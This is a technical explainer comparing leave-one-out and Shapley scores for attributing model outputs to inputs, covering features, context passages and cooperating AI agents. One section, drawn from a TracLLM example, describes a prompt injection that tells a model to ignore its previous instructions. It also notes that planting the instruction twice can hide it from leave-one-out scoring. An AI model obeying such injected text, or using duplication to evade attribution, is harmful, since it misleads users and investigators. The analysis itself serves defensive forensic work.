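An analyst rarely knows whether v is submodular or supermodular, and many functions are neither. *Dynamic Coalition Formation* notes that conflicting agents can break the pattern of diminishing returns. Comparing the LOO and add-one-first scores can sometimes rule out one or both properties. In the museum prompt, the closing time adds 1 on its own and 3 when added last, so v is not submodular. The guided tour adds 0.5 on its own and −0.5 when added last, so v is not supermodular.

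The formula for the gap between the two scores can also show that an explanation of the gap is wrong. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a case where a game-theoretic reference method gives three agent roles credits of 3, 11 and 0, but LOO gives them 0, 8 and 0. The paper says there was no redundancy and attributes the difference to LOO losing credit that depends on cooperation. If the reference credits are Shapley values for the same v, that explanation has the sign wrong, because complementarity raises LOO above Shapley and only a net redundancy can lower it below. If the third role contributes nothing, the figures match a game in which the first role is worth 6 alone, the second is worth 14 alone, and the two are worth 14 together, so the second role covers everything that the first one does.

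### The midpoint rule

When no interaction involves more than two inputs, the Shapley value lies exactly halfway between the add-one-first score and the LOO score. To prove it, let a be the input's add-one-first score and J the sum of all its pair interactions. Then

LOO(i) = a + J

Shapley(i) = a + J/2

and the mean of a and a + J is a + J/2. All the Shapley values then require only v(∅), v(N), the n values with one input present and the n values with one input missing. That makes 2n + 2 evaluations, or 198 for a context of 98 sentences.

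A second example from Chang and colleagues shows the rule at work:

f = 10σ(7x₁ + 6x₂) + 10σ(2x₃ + 0.1x₄)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1 and flattens at both ends. Input 1 adds 4.99 alone but 0.02 when it comes last, because input 2 has already brought the first sigmoid close to its maximum. Input 3 adds 3.81 alone and 3.66 when it comes last. The means, 2.51 for input 1 and 3.73 for input 3, match the Shapley values that Chang and colleagues give. The rule works even though a sigmoid is far from linear, because inputs 1 and 2 interact only with each other, and so do inputs 3 and 4.

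Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove a related result about a method that needs 2n evaluations. The method adds the inputs in any order, then in the reverse order, and averages each input's two contributions. In any pair, each input comes after the other in exactly one of the two orders and receives their interaction there, so on average it gets half. The SHAP software manual already stated this result, but Mayer and Wüthrich could not find a published proof.

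They also show that KernelSHAP has a similar property. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear regression to v at a sample of subsets. If the sample includes the complement of every subset in it, and enough different subsets, the estimates are exact when inputs interact only in pairs. *PolySHAP* (2026) explains that this is because adding the complements produces the same estimates as a larger regression with a separate term for every pair of inputs.

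The rule fails with three-way interactions. For example, the AND of three inputs outputs 1 only if all three are present. Each input has an add-one-first score of 0 and a LOO score of 1, so the midpoint is 1/2, but the Shapley value is 1/3. The error is larger for a majority vote among three inputs. One vote alone isn't enough for a majority, and when all three agree, no single vote is necessary. Both scores and their midpoint are therefore 0, while the Shapley value is again 1/3.

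*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) describes an input's average contribution as a polynomial in p, the probability that each of the other inputs is present. The polynomial equals the add-one-first score at p = 0 and the LOO score at p = 1, and its average over that range is the Shapley value. If there are only pair interactions, the polynomial is a straight line, so the Shapley value is the midpoint between the add-one-first and LOO scores. A three-way interaction adds a p² term, which bends the line. The midpoint then gives each member half of that interaction, while the Shapley value gives a third, so the midpoint is off by 1/6 of the interaction. The error is 1/4 for a four-way interaction and approaches 1/2 as the interacting sets grow.

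Mayer and Wüthrich test their shortcut on a function of five inputs. The first two interact only as a pair, and the other three have a three-way interaction.

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | −0.82 | −0.18 | −1.11 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| One ordering and its reverse | −0.82 | −0.18 | −1.55 | 1.48 | 0.34 |

The first two estimates are exact, but the fourth is more than twice what it should be. The last three still add up to the correct total of 0.27. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that when the inputs fall into groups that don't interact with one another, the estimates in each group always add up to the correct total for that group. The shortcut can therefore misdivide credit only within a group.

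The midpoint rule sometimes holds beyond pairs. *On the coincidence of the Prenucleolus and the Shapley Value* (Kar, Mitra and Mutuswami, 2005) gives a more general condition. If i's contributions to the two groups add up to the same total however the other inputs are split in two, then its Shapley value is half that total. When one group is empty, the total is the add-one-first score plus LOO, so the Shapley value is the midpoint of those two scores. The proof again pairs each ordering with its reverse.

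XOR of four inputs, which outputs 1 when an odd number of them are present, meets this condition. An input adds 1 to a set of even size and subtracts 1 from a set of odd size. Splitting the other three inputs into two groups always gives one of even size and one of odd size, so the input's contributions to the two groups sum to 0. The add-one-first score is 1, LOO is −1, and the Shapley value is 0, halfway between them, even though each three-way interaction is 4 and the four-way interaction is −8.

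This example also shows an error in Mayer and Wüthrich's paper. They suggest testing for interactions among more than two inputs by repeating the paired KernelSHAP calculation with different subsets. Different results do prove that such interactions exist, but identical results don't prove that there are only pair interactions, as the paper claims. XOR of four inputs gives 0 for every input whichever subsets are used, so the test would miss its larger interactions.

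### Agreement without additivity

The two scores can be equal even when inputs interact strongly, because large interactions can cancel. For example, an input may be complementary to a second input and equally redundant with a third, with interactions of 1 and −1 that cancel in both scores.

The scores can even agree for every input at once. Here is a game with three interchangeable inputs, in which v depends only on how many are present:

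| Inputs present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

LOO and Shapley scores can agree even when a model is not additive. Suppose the first of three inputs to arrive adds 1 to the output, the second adds 3 and the third adds 2, whatever order they arrive in. Each input's LOO score is what it adds when it arrives last, which is 2. Its Shapley value is the average of the three amounts, which is also 2. The LOO scores add up to the total of 6, as they would in an additive model, but each pair interaction is 2 and the three-way interaction is −3. An analyst who assumed the model was additive would expect removing two inputs to lower the output by 4, but it would fall by 5.

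In this game, the add-one-first score of 1 would reveal the problem, but with four inputs that check can also fail. If v is 0, 2, 5, 6 and 8 for zero to four inputs, the successive contributions are 2, 3, 1 and 2. Each input's add-one-first score, LOO score and Shapley value are then all 2, although the middle contributions are 3 and 1.

With only two inputs, v must be additive if the LOO and Shapley scores agree, because the scores differ by half of the inputs' interaction. The same is true when v is submodular or supermodular and the scores agree for every input. If v is submodular, LOO is an input's smallest marginal contribution, and the Shapley value is a weighted average of all its marginal contributions, with every weight positive. The two scores can be equal only if all those contributions are equal, so each input must add the same amount to every set.

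## Why can an input that matters score zero?

A leave-one-out score of zero can mean that an input has no effect, or that a redundant input had the same effect while the first was missing. LOO's main weakness is that every input in a redundant group can score zero, even though removing the whole group would change the output completely.

### Two passages with the same date

In an example from *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025), a user asks a language model when the second season of the television series *Andor* comes out. One passage in the prompt gives the date, April 22, 2025. Another contains a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker hides in a document. It tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and output that same date.

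Suppose the model gives the date a probability of 0.95 with both passages present, 0.93 with either one alone and 0.01 with neither (these numbers are invented). Removing only the injected instruction lowers the probability to 0.93, because the other passage still contains the date. Removing only the other passage also lowers it to 0.93. Each passage therefore gets a LOO score of 0.02, about what an irrelevant sentence might get, even though removing both would lower the probability by 0.94. Each passage's Shapley value is 0.47, the average of the 0.92 it adds when it comes first and the 0.02 it adds when it comes second.

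For someone investigating an attack, this is a serious failure because LOO gives the injected instruction a score near zero. An attacker could cause this deliberately by planting the instruction twice.

Wang and colleagues respond by computing several scores for each passage and keeping the largest. The add-one-first score is high for both *Andor* passages. LOO works better for complementary passages such as "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie", because neither alone shows that Alice is taller than Charlie. Taking the larger score handles both cases, but the result is still zero for a majority vote in which all three inputs agree, because both scores are zero.

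### Agents with clones

Redundancy is also a problem when scoring AI agents that work as a team. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes three agents that all give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Any one of them is enough, so each agent's LOO score is 14 − 14 = 0, while its Shapley value is 14/3, or about 4.7.

The paper also tests LOO on 50 medical questions, using three agents that each handle a separate part of the problem. It compares the LOO scores with exact Shapley values using Kendall's tau, which measures how similar two rankings are and is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Tau was 0.575 for the original three agents. It fell to 0 when an identical clone of each agent was added to the team, because every agent's LOO score was then zero and there was no ranking to compare.

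The clone test looks like a calculation rather than a new experiment. The paper lists four runs per question for leave-one-out, but a team of six agents would need seven. The other methods' results are also identical with and without clones. The zero scores are still correct for perfect clones, but the test can't show how often one real agent can make up for another's absence.

Two cases from the same experiment are better evidence because nobody built the redundancy in. One question was worth 7 points for recognising that skin ulcers from the North African desert may be a sign of leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease. Agents A and B both named the disease and agent C didn't, so A and B each have a LOO score of 0 and a Shapley value of 3.5 on this item. In the other case, the graders took off 9 points if an answer failed to clearly oppose an unproven treatment, and every possible team of agents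 lost those points. Each agent again has a LOO score of 0, but its Shapley value is −3. An engineer looking for the agent at fault would not recover the points by removing any one of them, so redundancy can hide shared mistakes as well as shared successes.

### When the model already knows the answer

A passage can also be redundant with information outside the prompt. A language model stores a great deal of information from its training in its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. If a passage repeats some of that information, removing the passage may not change the output.

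*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) distinguishes whether a passage's text contributes to the response from whether the knowledge in it does. The answers are the same when the prompt is the only source of that knowledge, but they can differ when the model's weights also hold it. For example, a passage from a programming library's manual may correctly state that a command works in an older version. If the model learned this in training, the passage can get a low score even though it supports the answer. A system that discards low-scoring passages would then remove evidence that a user needs to check the answer.

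Shapley values also give zero to a passage that states a fact the model has already learned. Let v be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, and suppose the prompt holds a single passage. Before the model learns the fact, v is 0 without the passage and 1 with it, so the passage's LOO score and Shapley value are both 1. Afterward, v is 1 either way, and both scores are 0, because Shapley values divide up v(N) − v(∅) and that difference is now zero. The passage would get half the credit only if the analyst treated the learned knowledge as another input and could remove it, which is much harder than deleting text.

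Trinh and colleagues approximated this by adding knowledge instead of removing it. They trained three open models further on a set of cybersecurity documents and compared each model before and after. Without any documents in the prompt, Llama 3 8B went from 42 to 77 percent correct on multiple-choice questions after this training, and Qwen3 8B went from 54 to 97 percent. They then built a dataset of 1,987 questions with six passages each, three from the training documents and three from documents left out of the training.

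They tested four attribution methods, including AttriBoT, which approximates LOO, and TokenShapley, which applies Shapley values to the model's internal representations. They used four measures:

- The base-model score asks whether the top-ranked passages are both sufficient and necessary before the extra training. It combines the share of the context's benefit that these passages provide alone with the share that disappears without them.
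- Consistency is the agreement between a method's rankings before and after training, with most of the weight on the top ranks. Identical rankings score 1.
- Preservation combines the first two measures in one number.
- Source separation is the share of passages that a method correctly labels as known from training or new in the prompt. Guessing would get half of them right.

Consistency ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, with AttriBoT scoring 0.36, 0.34 and 0.47 on the three models. Two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.33 on average, so these scores are very low. When a model already knows the answer, all the LOO scores may be close to zero, so tiny differences decide the ranking. But further training also changes a model in other ways, and comparing the further-trained model only with the original can't show how much of the change in ranking comes from the new knowledge.

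Source separation was close to guessing for every method, with a best result of 0.52. Trinh and colleagues measured it only on questions that the trained model answered correctly with no passages. The model doesn't need any of the six passages for those questions, so there is little reason to expect that removing a new passage would affect its output more than removing a familiar one.

The base-model results also show redundancy among the passages themselves. On Qwen3 32B, AttriBoT's top-ranked passage provided 56 percent of the context's benefit on its own. Removing it from the full context reduced that benefit by only 7 percent, so the other passages could make up for most of its contribution.

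### Partial redundancy

Inputs are often imperfect substitutes, and then redundancy lowers their LOO scores without bringing them to zero. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Winner-Takes-All*, use a value function that shows this well. They train language models on mathematics problems. The model writes eight solutions to each problem, and the training rewards solutions that are correct and differ from the others. A second model turns each solution into a vector u, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If m correct solutions have the same vector, their value as a group is

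v = log(1 + ηm‖u‖²)

where ‖u‖ is the length of the vector and η is a positive constant. Each copy adds something, but less than the one before. The scores of each copy are

LOO = log(1 + ηm‖u‖²) − log(1 + η(m − 1)‖u‖²)

Shapley = (1/m) × log(1 + ηm‖u‖²)

The Shapley formula follows from symmetry and efficiency. Here are the results when η‖u‖² is 1.

| Number of copies | Value of the group | LOO of each copy | Sum of LOO scores | Shapley value of each copy |
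|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 2.40 | 0.095 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 4.62 | 0.010 | 1.00 | 0.046 |

With ten copies, the LOO scores add up to only 40 percent of the group's value. That share keeps falling as the group grows, because the sum never exceeds 1. Chen and colleagues call this "mutual masking" and use Shapley values to reduce it. But the Shapley value of each copy falls too, from 0.69 for a single solution to 0.046 for one of a hundred copies. Someone who looked only at individual scores could still overlook a large group of copies.

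The choice of score affects training because the method divides a fixed reward in proportion to the scores. Suppose all eight solutions are correct, seven are identical, and the eighth is unrelated to them. The eighth gets 25 percent of the reward under Shapley and 43 percent under LOO. LOO therefore penalizes repetition more, but when Chen and colleagues replaced Shapley values with LOO, a language model's rating of the variety of the solutions fell from 2.58 to 2.17 out of 10.

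Accuracy also fell, from 49.0 to 48.2 percent on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The exam has 30 problems, so the difference is about a quarter of one problem, which is weak evidence that Shapley values are better for accuracy.

### Overdetermined causes

Lawyers and philosophers met the same problem long before machine learning. LOO resembles the but-for test, which counts an event as a cause if the result would not have happened without it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes a forest fire in which lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough to start the fire. Removing just one of them would not have prevented the fire, so the but-for test counts neither as a cause. Philosophers call such a result overdetermined. If the wood had been so wet that the fire needed both, the test would have counted both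 as causes.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure that avoids the zero. An event can count as a cause if the result would have depended on it under somewhat different circumstances. Its degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the result depended on this event. Events that aren't causes get 0. For example, if a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, no single vote made the difference. But if five of the other voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6–5 and each remaining vote would have been decisive. Each of the 11 voters therefore has a responsibility of 1/6.

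The table compares this measure with LOO and Shapley values. For the elections, removing a voter means switching that person's vote, and the scores shown are for the winner's supporters.

| Case | LOO | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire, either cause enough | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Fire, both causes needed | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Election won 11–0 | 0 | 1/11 | 1/6 |
| Election won 6–5 | 1 | 1/6 | 1 |

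The Shapley value of the match is 1/2 in both fires, so it doesn't show whether the match was indispensable or superfluous. LOO does, but it also gives zero to an event that had nothing to do with the fire. The degree of responsibility separates all three cases. It is 1 for an indispensable cause, between 0 and 1 for a cause with backups, and 0 for an irrelevant event. However, the scores don't add up to a fixed total (the 11 voters' scores sum to 11/6), and finding k may require testing many combinations. The measure also needs a result that either happens or doesn't, whereas most value functions in attribution are continuous.

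Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility seems close to how people think. The survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports an experiment in which Gerstenberg and Lagnado asked people to judge how responsible each member of a group was for the group's result in a counting game. The measure predicted the answers better than a simple counterfactual test did.

Another of their examples shows a limit that LOO and Shapley share. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. LOO gives both throws 0, and Shapley gives both 1/2. Each method scores the two throws equally because v(S) records only whether the bottle breaks for each set of throwers, and swapping Suzy and Billy doesn't change the result. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy 1/2 and Billy 0, but only by adding information about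 whose rock hit the bottle. Similarly, the model in the *Andor* example may have taken the date from one passage and ignored the other. If the probabilities are the same with either passage alone, identifying the one it used requires evidence from inside the model, because no score based on removing passages can distinguish them.

### What the zero gets right

A LOO score of zero is correct when the question is whether an input can be removed. Deleting either *Andor* passage would leave the response almost unchanged, and a team of three identical agents would do just as well with two. A manager who relied on the Shapley value of 14/3 might keep paying for an agent the team doesn't need.

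*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* raises this objection to Shapley values for organisations that run many models and want to retire those they don't need. Besides its proof about two identical models, the paper simulates a system with a dominant model, a clone of it and a specialist. The clone got a high Shapley value, although the system would lose nothing without it. The specialist got a low value because it added little to overall performance, even though neither other model could imitate it.

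The paper proposes measuring uniqueness instead. A model's uniqueness is the difference between its output and the closest weighted average of the other models' outputs. The clone scored close to zero and the specialist scored highest. This measure can also detect redundancy when there are no copies, because a model may differ from every other model and still be close to a weighted average of them.

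Uniqueness isn't the same as a LOO score, however, because a model can behave unlike all the others without making the system better. The objection shows that a positive Shapley value is no evidence that an input is needed, but it isn't a reason to stop using Shapley values to divide credit, which is what Shapley designed them for.

An input's Shapley value can help explain why its LOO score is zero. If the Shapley value is clearly positive, the input contributes to some sets of inputs, but the other inputs make up for its absence when it is removed from the full set. If the Shapley value is also zero, the input may be irrelevant, its effects may cancel out, or the model may have already learned the same information in training.

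### Dropping several inputs at once

Deleting every input that has a LOO score of zero can remove all copies of an input that matters. With the three identical agents, it would delete the entire team and lose all 14 points. Uniqueness scores carry the same risk. The dominant model has a perfect clone among its peers, so both have a uniqueness of zero, and retiring every model with that score would remove them both.

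The size of the error follows from the interactions:

loss from removing i and j together = LOO(i) + LOO(j) − the sum of I(T) over all T that contain both i and j

In the *Andor* example, each passage adds 0.92 alone and the two together add 0.94, so their interaction is 0.94 − 0.92 − 0.92 = −0.90. The LOO scores add up to 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04, but the true loss from removing both passages is 0.04 + 0.90 = 0.94. The sum of LOO scores equals the true loss only if these interactions are absent or cancel out.

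The obvious precaution is to delete one input at a time and recompute all the scores before choosing the next. Once one of the *Andor* passages is gone, the LOO score of the other rises from 0.02 to 0.92, and the analyst knows to keep it. For a context of 98 sentences, this could take up to about 4,850 runs of the model, compared with 99 for a single round of LOO.

Small losses can still accumulate. Suppose the analyst starts with the ten identical solutions, which are worth 2.40 together, and keeps deleting copies as long as each deletion lowers the value by less than 0.2. The first deletion lowers it by 0.095, the second by 0.105 and the sixth by 0.18. The seventh would lower it by 0.22, so the analyst stops with four copies left. By then the group has lost 0.79, a third of its value. The analyst could prevent this by comparing each new total with the original value instead of the value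 one step earlier.

An analyst who has to choose which copy to keep can't use LOO to decide when the scores are tied. In the *Andor* example, the analyst could delete the passage that states the release date and keep the injected instruction. The model's answer would stay the same, but it would then depend entirely on the attacker's text.

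## Does averaging over subsets solve the problem of correlated features?

Exact copies are rare in tabular data, but correlated features are common. Large houses tend to have many rooms, for example, so a model that predicts house prices loses little accuracy without the number of rooms if it still has the floor area. Removing one feature at a time can therefore make both look unimportant, as it does with copies. Some statisticians recommend Shapley values for this reason. But Shapley values still depend on the correlation, and they can give some of the credit to features that the outcome doesn't depend on.

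### LOCO and the average over submodels

LOCO is the loss of accuracy when an analyst refits a model without one feature. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (Lei, G'Sell and colleagues, 2016) proposed it as a measure of importance that doesn't assume a linear model. LOCO needs only the prediction errors of two fitted models, so it works with any regression method.

The theory is simplest with unlimited data, when each model makes the best predictions its features allow. Let μ be the best prediction of the outcome Y from all the features, and μ₋ⱼ the best prediction without feature j. Under squared error,

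LOCO(j) = average of (Y − μ₋ⱼ)² − average of (Y − μ)² = average of (μ − μ₋ⱼ)²

The last expression is never negative, so with unlimited data an extra feature can't reduce accuracy. Dividing LOCO by the variance of Y gives the drop in R², the share of variance the model explains.

In a linear model, μ is a sum of terms βⱼXⱼ, and LOCO becomes

LOCO(j) = βⱼ² × the variance of Xⱼ that the other features leave unexplained

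because the smaller model can use only the part of Xⱼ that the other features predict. Suppose floor area and number of rooms are normally distributed, each with a variance of 1, and have a correlation of 0.9. Either one explains 0.9² = 81 percent of the other's variance, so each LOCO score is only 19 percent of what it would be without the correlation.

*Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) aims to explain an earlier experimental finding that LOCO scores resemble a regression's t-statistics more than its coefficients. A feature's t-statistic is its coefficient divided by the coefficient's standard error, which grows when the other features nearly determine that feature. In ordinary linear regression, the squared t-statistic equals the increase in total squared error from dropping the feature, divided by the estimated noise variance,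 so it is a rescaled LOCO score on the training data.

For the Shapley value, let v(S) be the reduction in squared error from using the features in S instead of always predicting the average outcome. Feature j's contribution to S is then its LOCO score in the submodel that contains only j and the features in S. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) point out in *Feature Importance* that the Shapley value is a weighted average of these scores over all such submodels.

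With two features, a feature's Shapley value is the average of the variance it explains alone and its LOCO score in the full model. The table shows both scores for an outcome Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise, where the features are again normally distributed with a variance of 1.

| Correlation | Explained by either feature alone | Explained by both | LOCO of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
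| −0.9 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 3.61 | 3.8 | 0.19 | 1.9 |

The outcome depends on the features in the same way in every row. LOCO falls to 0.19 for a strong correlation of either sign. The Shapley value nearly doubles when the correlation is positive and falls by 90 percent when it is negative, so averaging changes the effect of correlation but doesn't remove it. Correlated features also aren't always redundant. At a correlation of −0.9, the features largely cancel each other out, so each is nearly useless without the other, and LOCO is higher than the Shapley value.

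### Four cases with a linear model

Verdinelli and Wasserman argue that correlation can make both scores misleading. Their example is the linear model

Y = βX₁ + γX₂ + … + γX_d + noise

in which each feature has a variance of 1. They score X₁ in four cases. The features are either independent or identical, and the formula for Y uses either X₁ alone (γ = 0) or all the features except X₁ (β = 0).

| Case | Features | Formula for Y uses | LOCO of X₁ | Shapley value of X₁ |
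|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | independent | only X₁ | β² | β² |
| 2 | identical | only X₁ | 0 | β²/d |
| 3 | independent | all except X₁ | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | identical | all except X₁ | 0 | γ²(d − 1)²/d |

LOCO and the Shapley value are both right when the features are independent. In Case 2, X₁ is the only feature in the formula, but its LOCO is zero and its Shapley value is close to zero if d is large. In Case 4, X₁ isn't in the formula, but its Shapley value can be large.

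The 2023 preprint gives a different value for Case 4, γ²d², which can't be correct. When all the features are identical, Y is γ(d − 1) times their common value plus noise, so the model explains a variance of γ²(d − 1)². Any single feature can explain all of that variance, so the first feature in an ordering gets all the credit. X₁ comes first in 1/d of the orderings, which makes its Shapley value γ²(d − 1)²/d. With ten features and γ = 1, the explained variance is 81 and each feature gets 8.1. The preprint's formula would give each feature 100, for a total of 1,000.

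The preprint's general formula for a linear model, which covers one feature of interest and d others, confirms the correction. For identical features, it reduces to γ²d²/(d + 1), the corrected value for d + 1 features. The entry for Case 4 seems to be missing its divisor.

The qualitative point still holds after the correction, but exact copies are a poor test of any score. If γ equals β/(d − 1), Cases 2 and 4 produce exactly the same data, since Y is β times the common value plus noise in both. A score that depends only on the data therefore cannot be high for X₁ in Case 2 and low in Case 4. Verdinelli and Wasserman partly accept this, saying it makes sense to call the importance of X₁ in Case 2 "not estimable".

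*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) assumes that no feature is an exact function of the others, and suggests filtering out repeated features beforehand. Its example has two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.6, and an outcome equal to β times the first. This is a fairer test because the features sometimes differ and the outcome then follows the first, so it is possible to tell from the data that the second adds nothing. LOCO is 0.64β² for the first feature and 0 for the second. The exact Shapley values are 0.82β² and 0.18β², so 18 percent of the credit goes to a feature with no effect on the outcome. The paper's estimates of these values from 10,000 simulated cases also gave the second feature a positive score.

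### Do the axioms suit features?

Shapley's axioms are the main argument for Shapley values, but Verdinelli and Wasserman doubt that these axioms make sense outside game theory. They object, among other things, that the axioms refer to every submodel, although most submodels predict badly and nobody would use them. LOCO compares only the full model with the full model minus one feature. However, the full model is also a submodel of the one the analyst could have built with more features, and LOCO depends even more than Shapley values do on which features the analyst happened to collect. For example, adding an exact copy of an independent feature halves the feature's Shapley value but reduces its LOCO score to zero.

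They also object to efficiency, the axiom that makes the scores add up to the total, because they see no reason why importance should be additive. The objection seems right for correlated features. If floor area and number of rooms each explain the same 70 percent of the variation in prices, nothing in the data determines how much of it belongs to each. Shapley's equal split is a reasonable convention, but another would fit the data equally well.

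Their third complaint, that a Shapley value has no direct meaning, goes too far. "What does a Shapley value of 7.2 mean?" they ask. It means that adding the feature to a random subset of the others reduces the error by 7.2 on average, if every subset size is equally likely. LOCO is the increase in error when an analyst drops the feature. A Shapley value is harder to use because hardly anyone chooses features by adding them to random subsets.

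The axioms also don't show that the scores are good for choosing features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen and concludes that the value function has to match the purpose of the selection.

Verdinelli and Wasserman propose three axioms of their own:

- Functional dependence. A feature scores zero if and only if the best prediction μ doesn't depend on it.
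- Freedom from correlation. The score doesn't change if the relationship between the feature and the other features changes while everything else stays the same.
- Linear agreement. In a linear model, the score of feature j is βⱼ².

The example with a correlation of 0.6 shows that the Shapley value violates functional dependence. Correlation between features generally affects both LOCO and the Shapley value.

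Reyero Lobo and colleagues reject freedom from correlation as a general requirement. In their house-price example, an analyst who wants to know what each feature contributes uniquely should give less importance to floor area and number of rooms because they overlap, but one who wants to know which features are useful predictors should not. They instead propose a single axiom, that a feature scores zero if and only if it adds no information about the outcome once all the other features are known. LOCO satisfies this axiom, but the Shapley value doesn't.

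This settles the question only for someone who already thinks that importance means unique information. Reyero Lobo and colleagues defend the axiom by citing Covert, Lundberg and Lee's definition of important features as those whose absence makes a model worse. But Covert and his co-authors recommend Shapley values in the same paper, and they consider the effect of removing several features together.

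### The case for shared credit

*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) introduced SAGE, which applies the Shapley value to a model's accuracy over a whole dataset. Covert and colleagues say one advantage of SAGE is that two perfectly correlated features get the same positive score instead of both looking unimportant.

Williamson and Feng (2020) say in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* that Shapley values "clearly address the issue of correlated features". Owen and Prieur (2017) had argued in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* that Shapley values remove conceptual problems that other ways of dividing variance have when inputs depend on one another. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) points out that LOCO measures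 only the part of a feature's value that it doesn't share with other features, so it can miss how useful a correlated group is as a whole.

Williamson and Feng consider hospitals deciding which measurements to collect for predicting patients' outcomes. If two blood tests give nearly the same useful information, a hospital can't tell from either their LOCO scores or their Shapley values that it should keep just one. Unlike LOCO scores, Shapley values at least show that the tests are useful, and they are more relevant if the hospital doesn't yet know which other measurements will be available.

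Covert and colleagues note that SAGE may give a positive score to a feature that the model doesn't use, and that this may sometimes be desirable. For example, a lender's model might ignore age but rely on years since an applicant's first job. An auditor who saw a positive score for age would learn that the model's decisions vary with age, but couldn't conclude that the model uses age directly.

Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, 2026) accept both kinds of score for different purposes. They use LOCO to look for the smallest set of features that allows the best prediction, and describe SAGE as identifying every feature linked to the outcome. A biologist might want the small set for a diagnostic test and the full list for studying how a disease works.

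### Dilution among copies

When correlated features share credit, each feature's share shrinks as the number of them grows. If the earlier game with documents A, B and C had four copies instead of two, each copy's Shapley value would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. Each would then rank below C, at 0.3, even though the information the copies share would still be worth 1. An analyst can therefore lower a measurement's rank by splitting it into several near-identical columns, without changing the predictions.

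Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) examine this problem in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*. Malware detectors use many features of the same file, and one underlying fact can affect several of them. For example, compressing a program to hide its contents changes the statistics of both its bytes and its text strings. Suppose m features each reveal the same fact and the detector uses only one of them. If the removal rule fills in missing features from those still present, whichever of the m features is added first reveals the fact and gets all the credit for it. Each is equally likely to come first, so averaging gives each 1/m of the credit, including the m − 1 features that the detector does not use.

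Mohseni and colleagues also show that the sign of an unused feature's score can depend on the dataset. If a detector uses only feature B, the Shapley value of a second feature R on a given file is half the difference between the detector's average output for files with the same value of R and its average output for all files. R's score for the same file and detector can therefore be positive in one collection of files and negative in another.

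Adding one exact copy of each of 20 features to the EMBER-2018 malware dataset cut the originals' total attribution in a LightGBM detector from 4.08 to 2.06. This loss of 49.5 percent is very close to the predicted half. The copies received 2.26. With up to 100 copies, the average loss was 44.6 percent, much less than the formula predicts for so many copies. XGBoost, another method for building decision trees, gave erratic results. Some groups of features lost more than 80 percent of their attribution, while others occasionally gained.

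The experiment confirms that copies draw credit away from the original features, but it is weaker evidence that the credit goes to features the detector doesn't use. Mohseni and colleagues describe the detectors as fixed, yet they explain the XGBoost results by how the algorithm selects between identical features when it builds its trees, which happens during training. If they retrained the detectors after adding the copies, some of the copies may have gained credit because the new detectors used them.

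Correlated features can also make rankings change when a model is retrained. If two features are nearly interchangeable, one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on the first, and another an equally accurate model that relies mostly on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can then reflect each model, stay the same after retraining, and order every feature without ties. The paper found unstable SHAP rankings in 68 percent of the 77 public datasets it surveyed. Averaging scores over many models can make a ranking stable, but interchangeable features then have to tie.

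### Taking the minimum instead of the average

Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, argue that the average is the wrong summary for choosing features. In their example, X₁ is random, X₂ is X₁ plus noise, X₃ is X₂ plus noise, and the outcome Y is X₃ plus noise. The noise terms are independent, each with variance 1. Once X₃ is known, X₁ and X₂ provide no further information about Y.

X₁ alone explains a variance of 1, X₂ explains 2 and X₃ explains 3. A set of features explains as much as its latest member does. This gives the following marginal contributions:

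| Order | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂, X₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₁, X₃, X₂ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| X₂, X₁, X₃ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X₂, X₃, X₁ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X₃, X₁, X₂ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| X₃, X₂, X₁ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.83 |
| Minimum (MinShap) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| LOCO | 0 | 0 | 1 |

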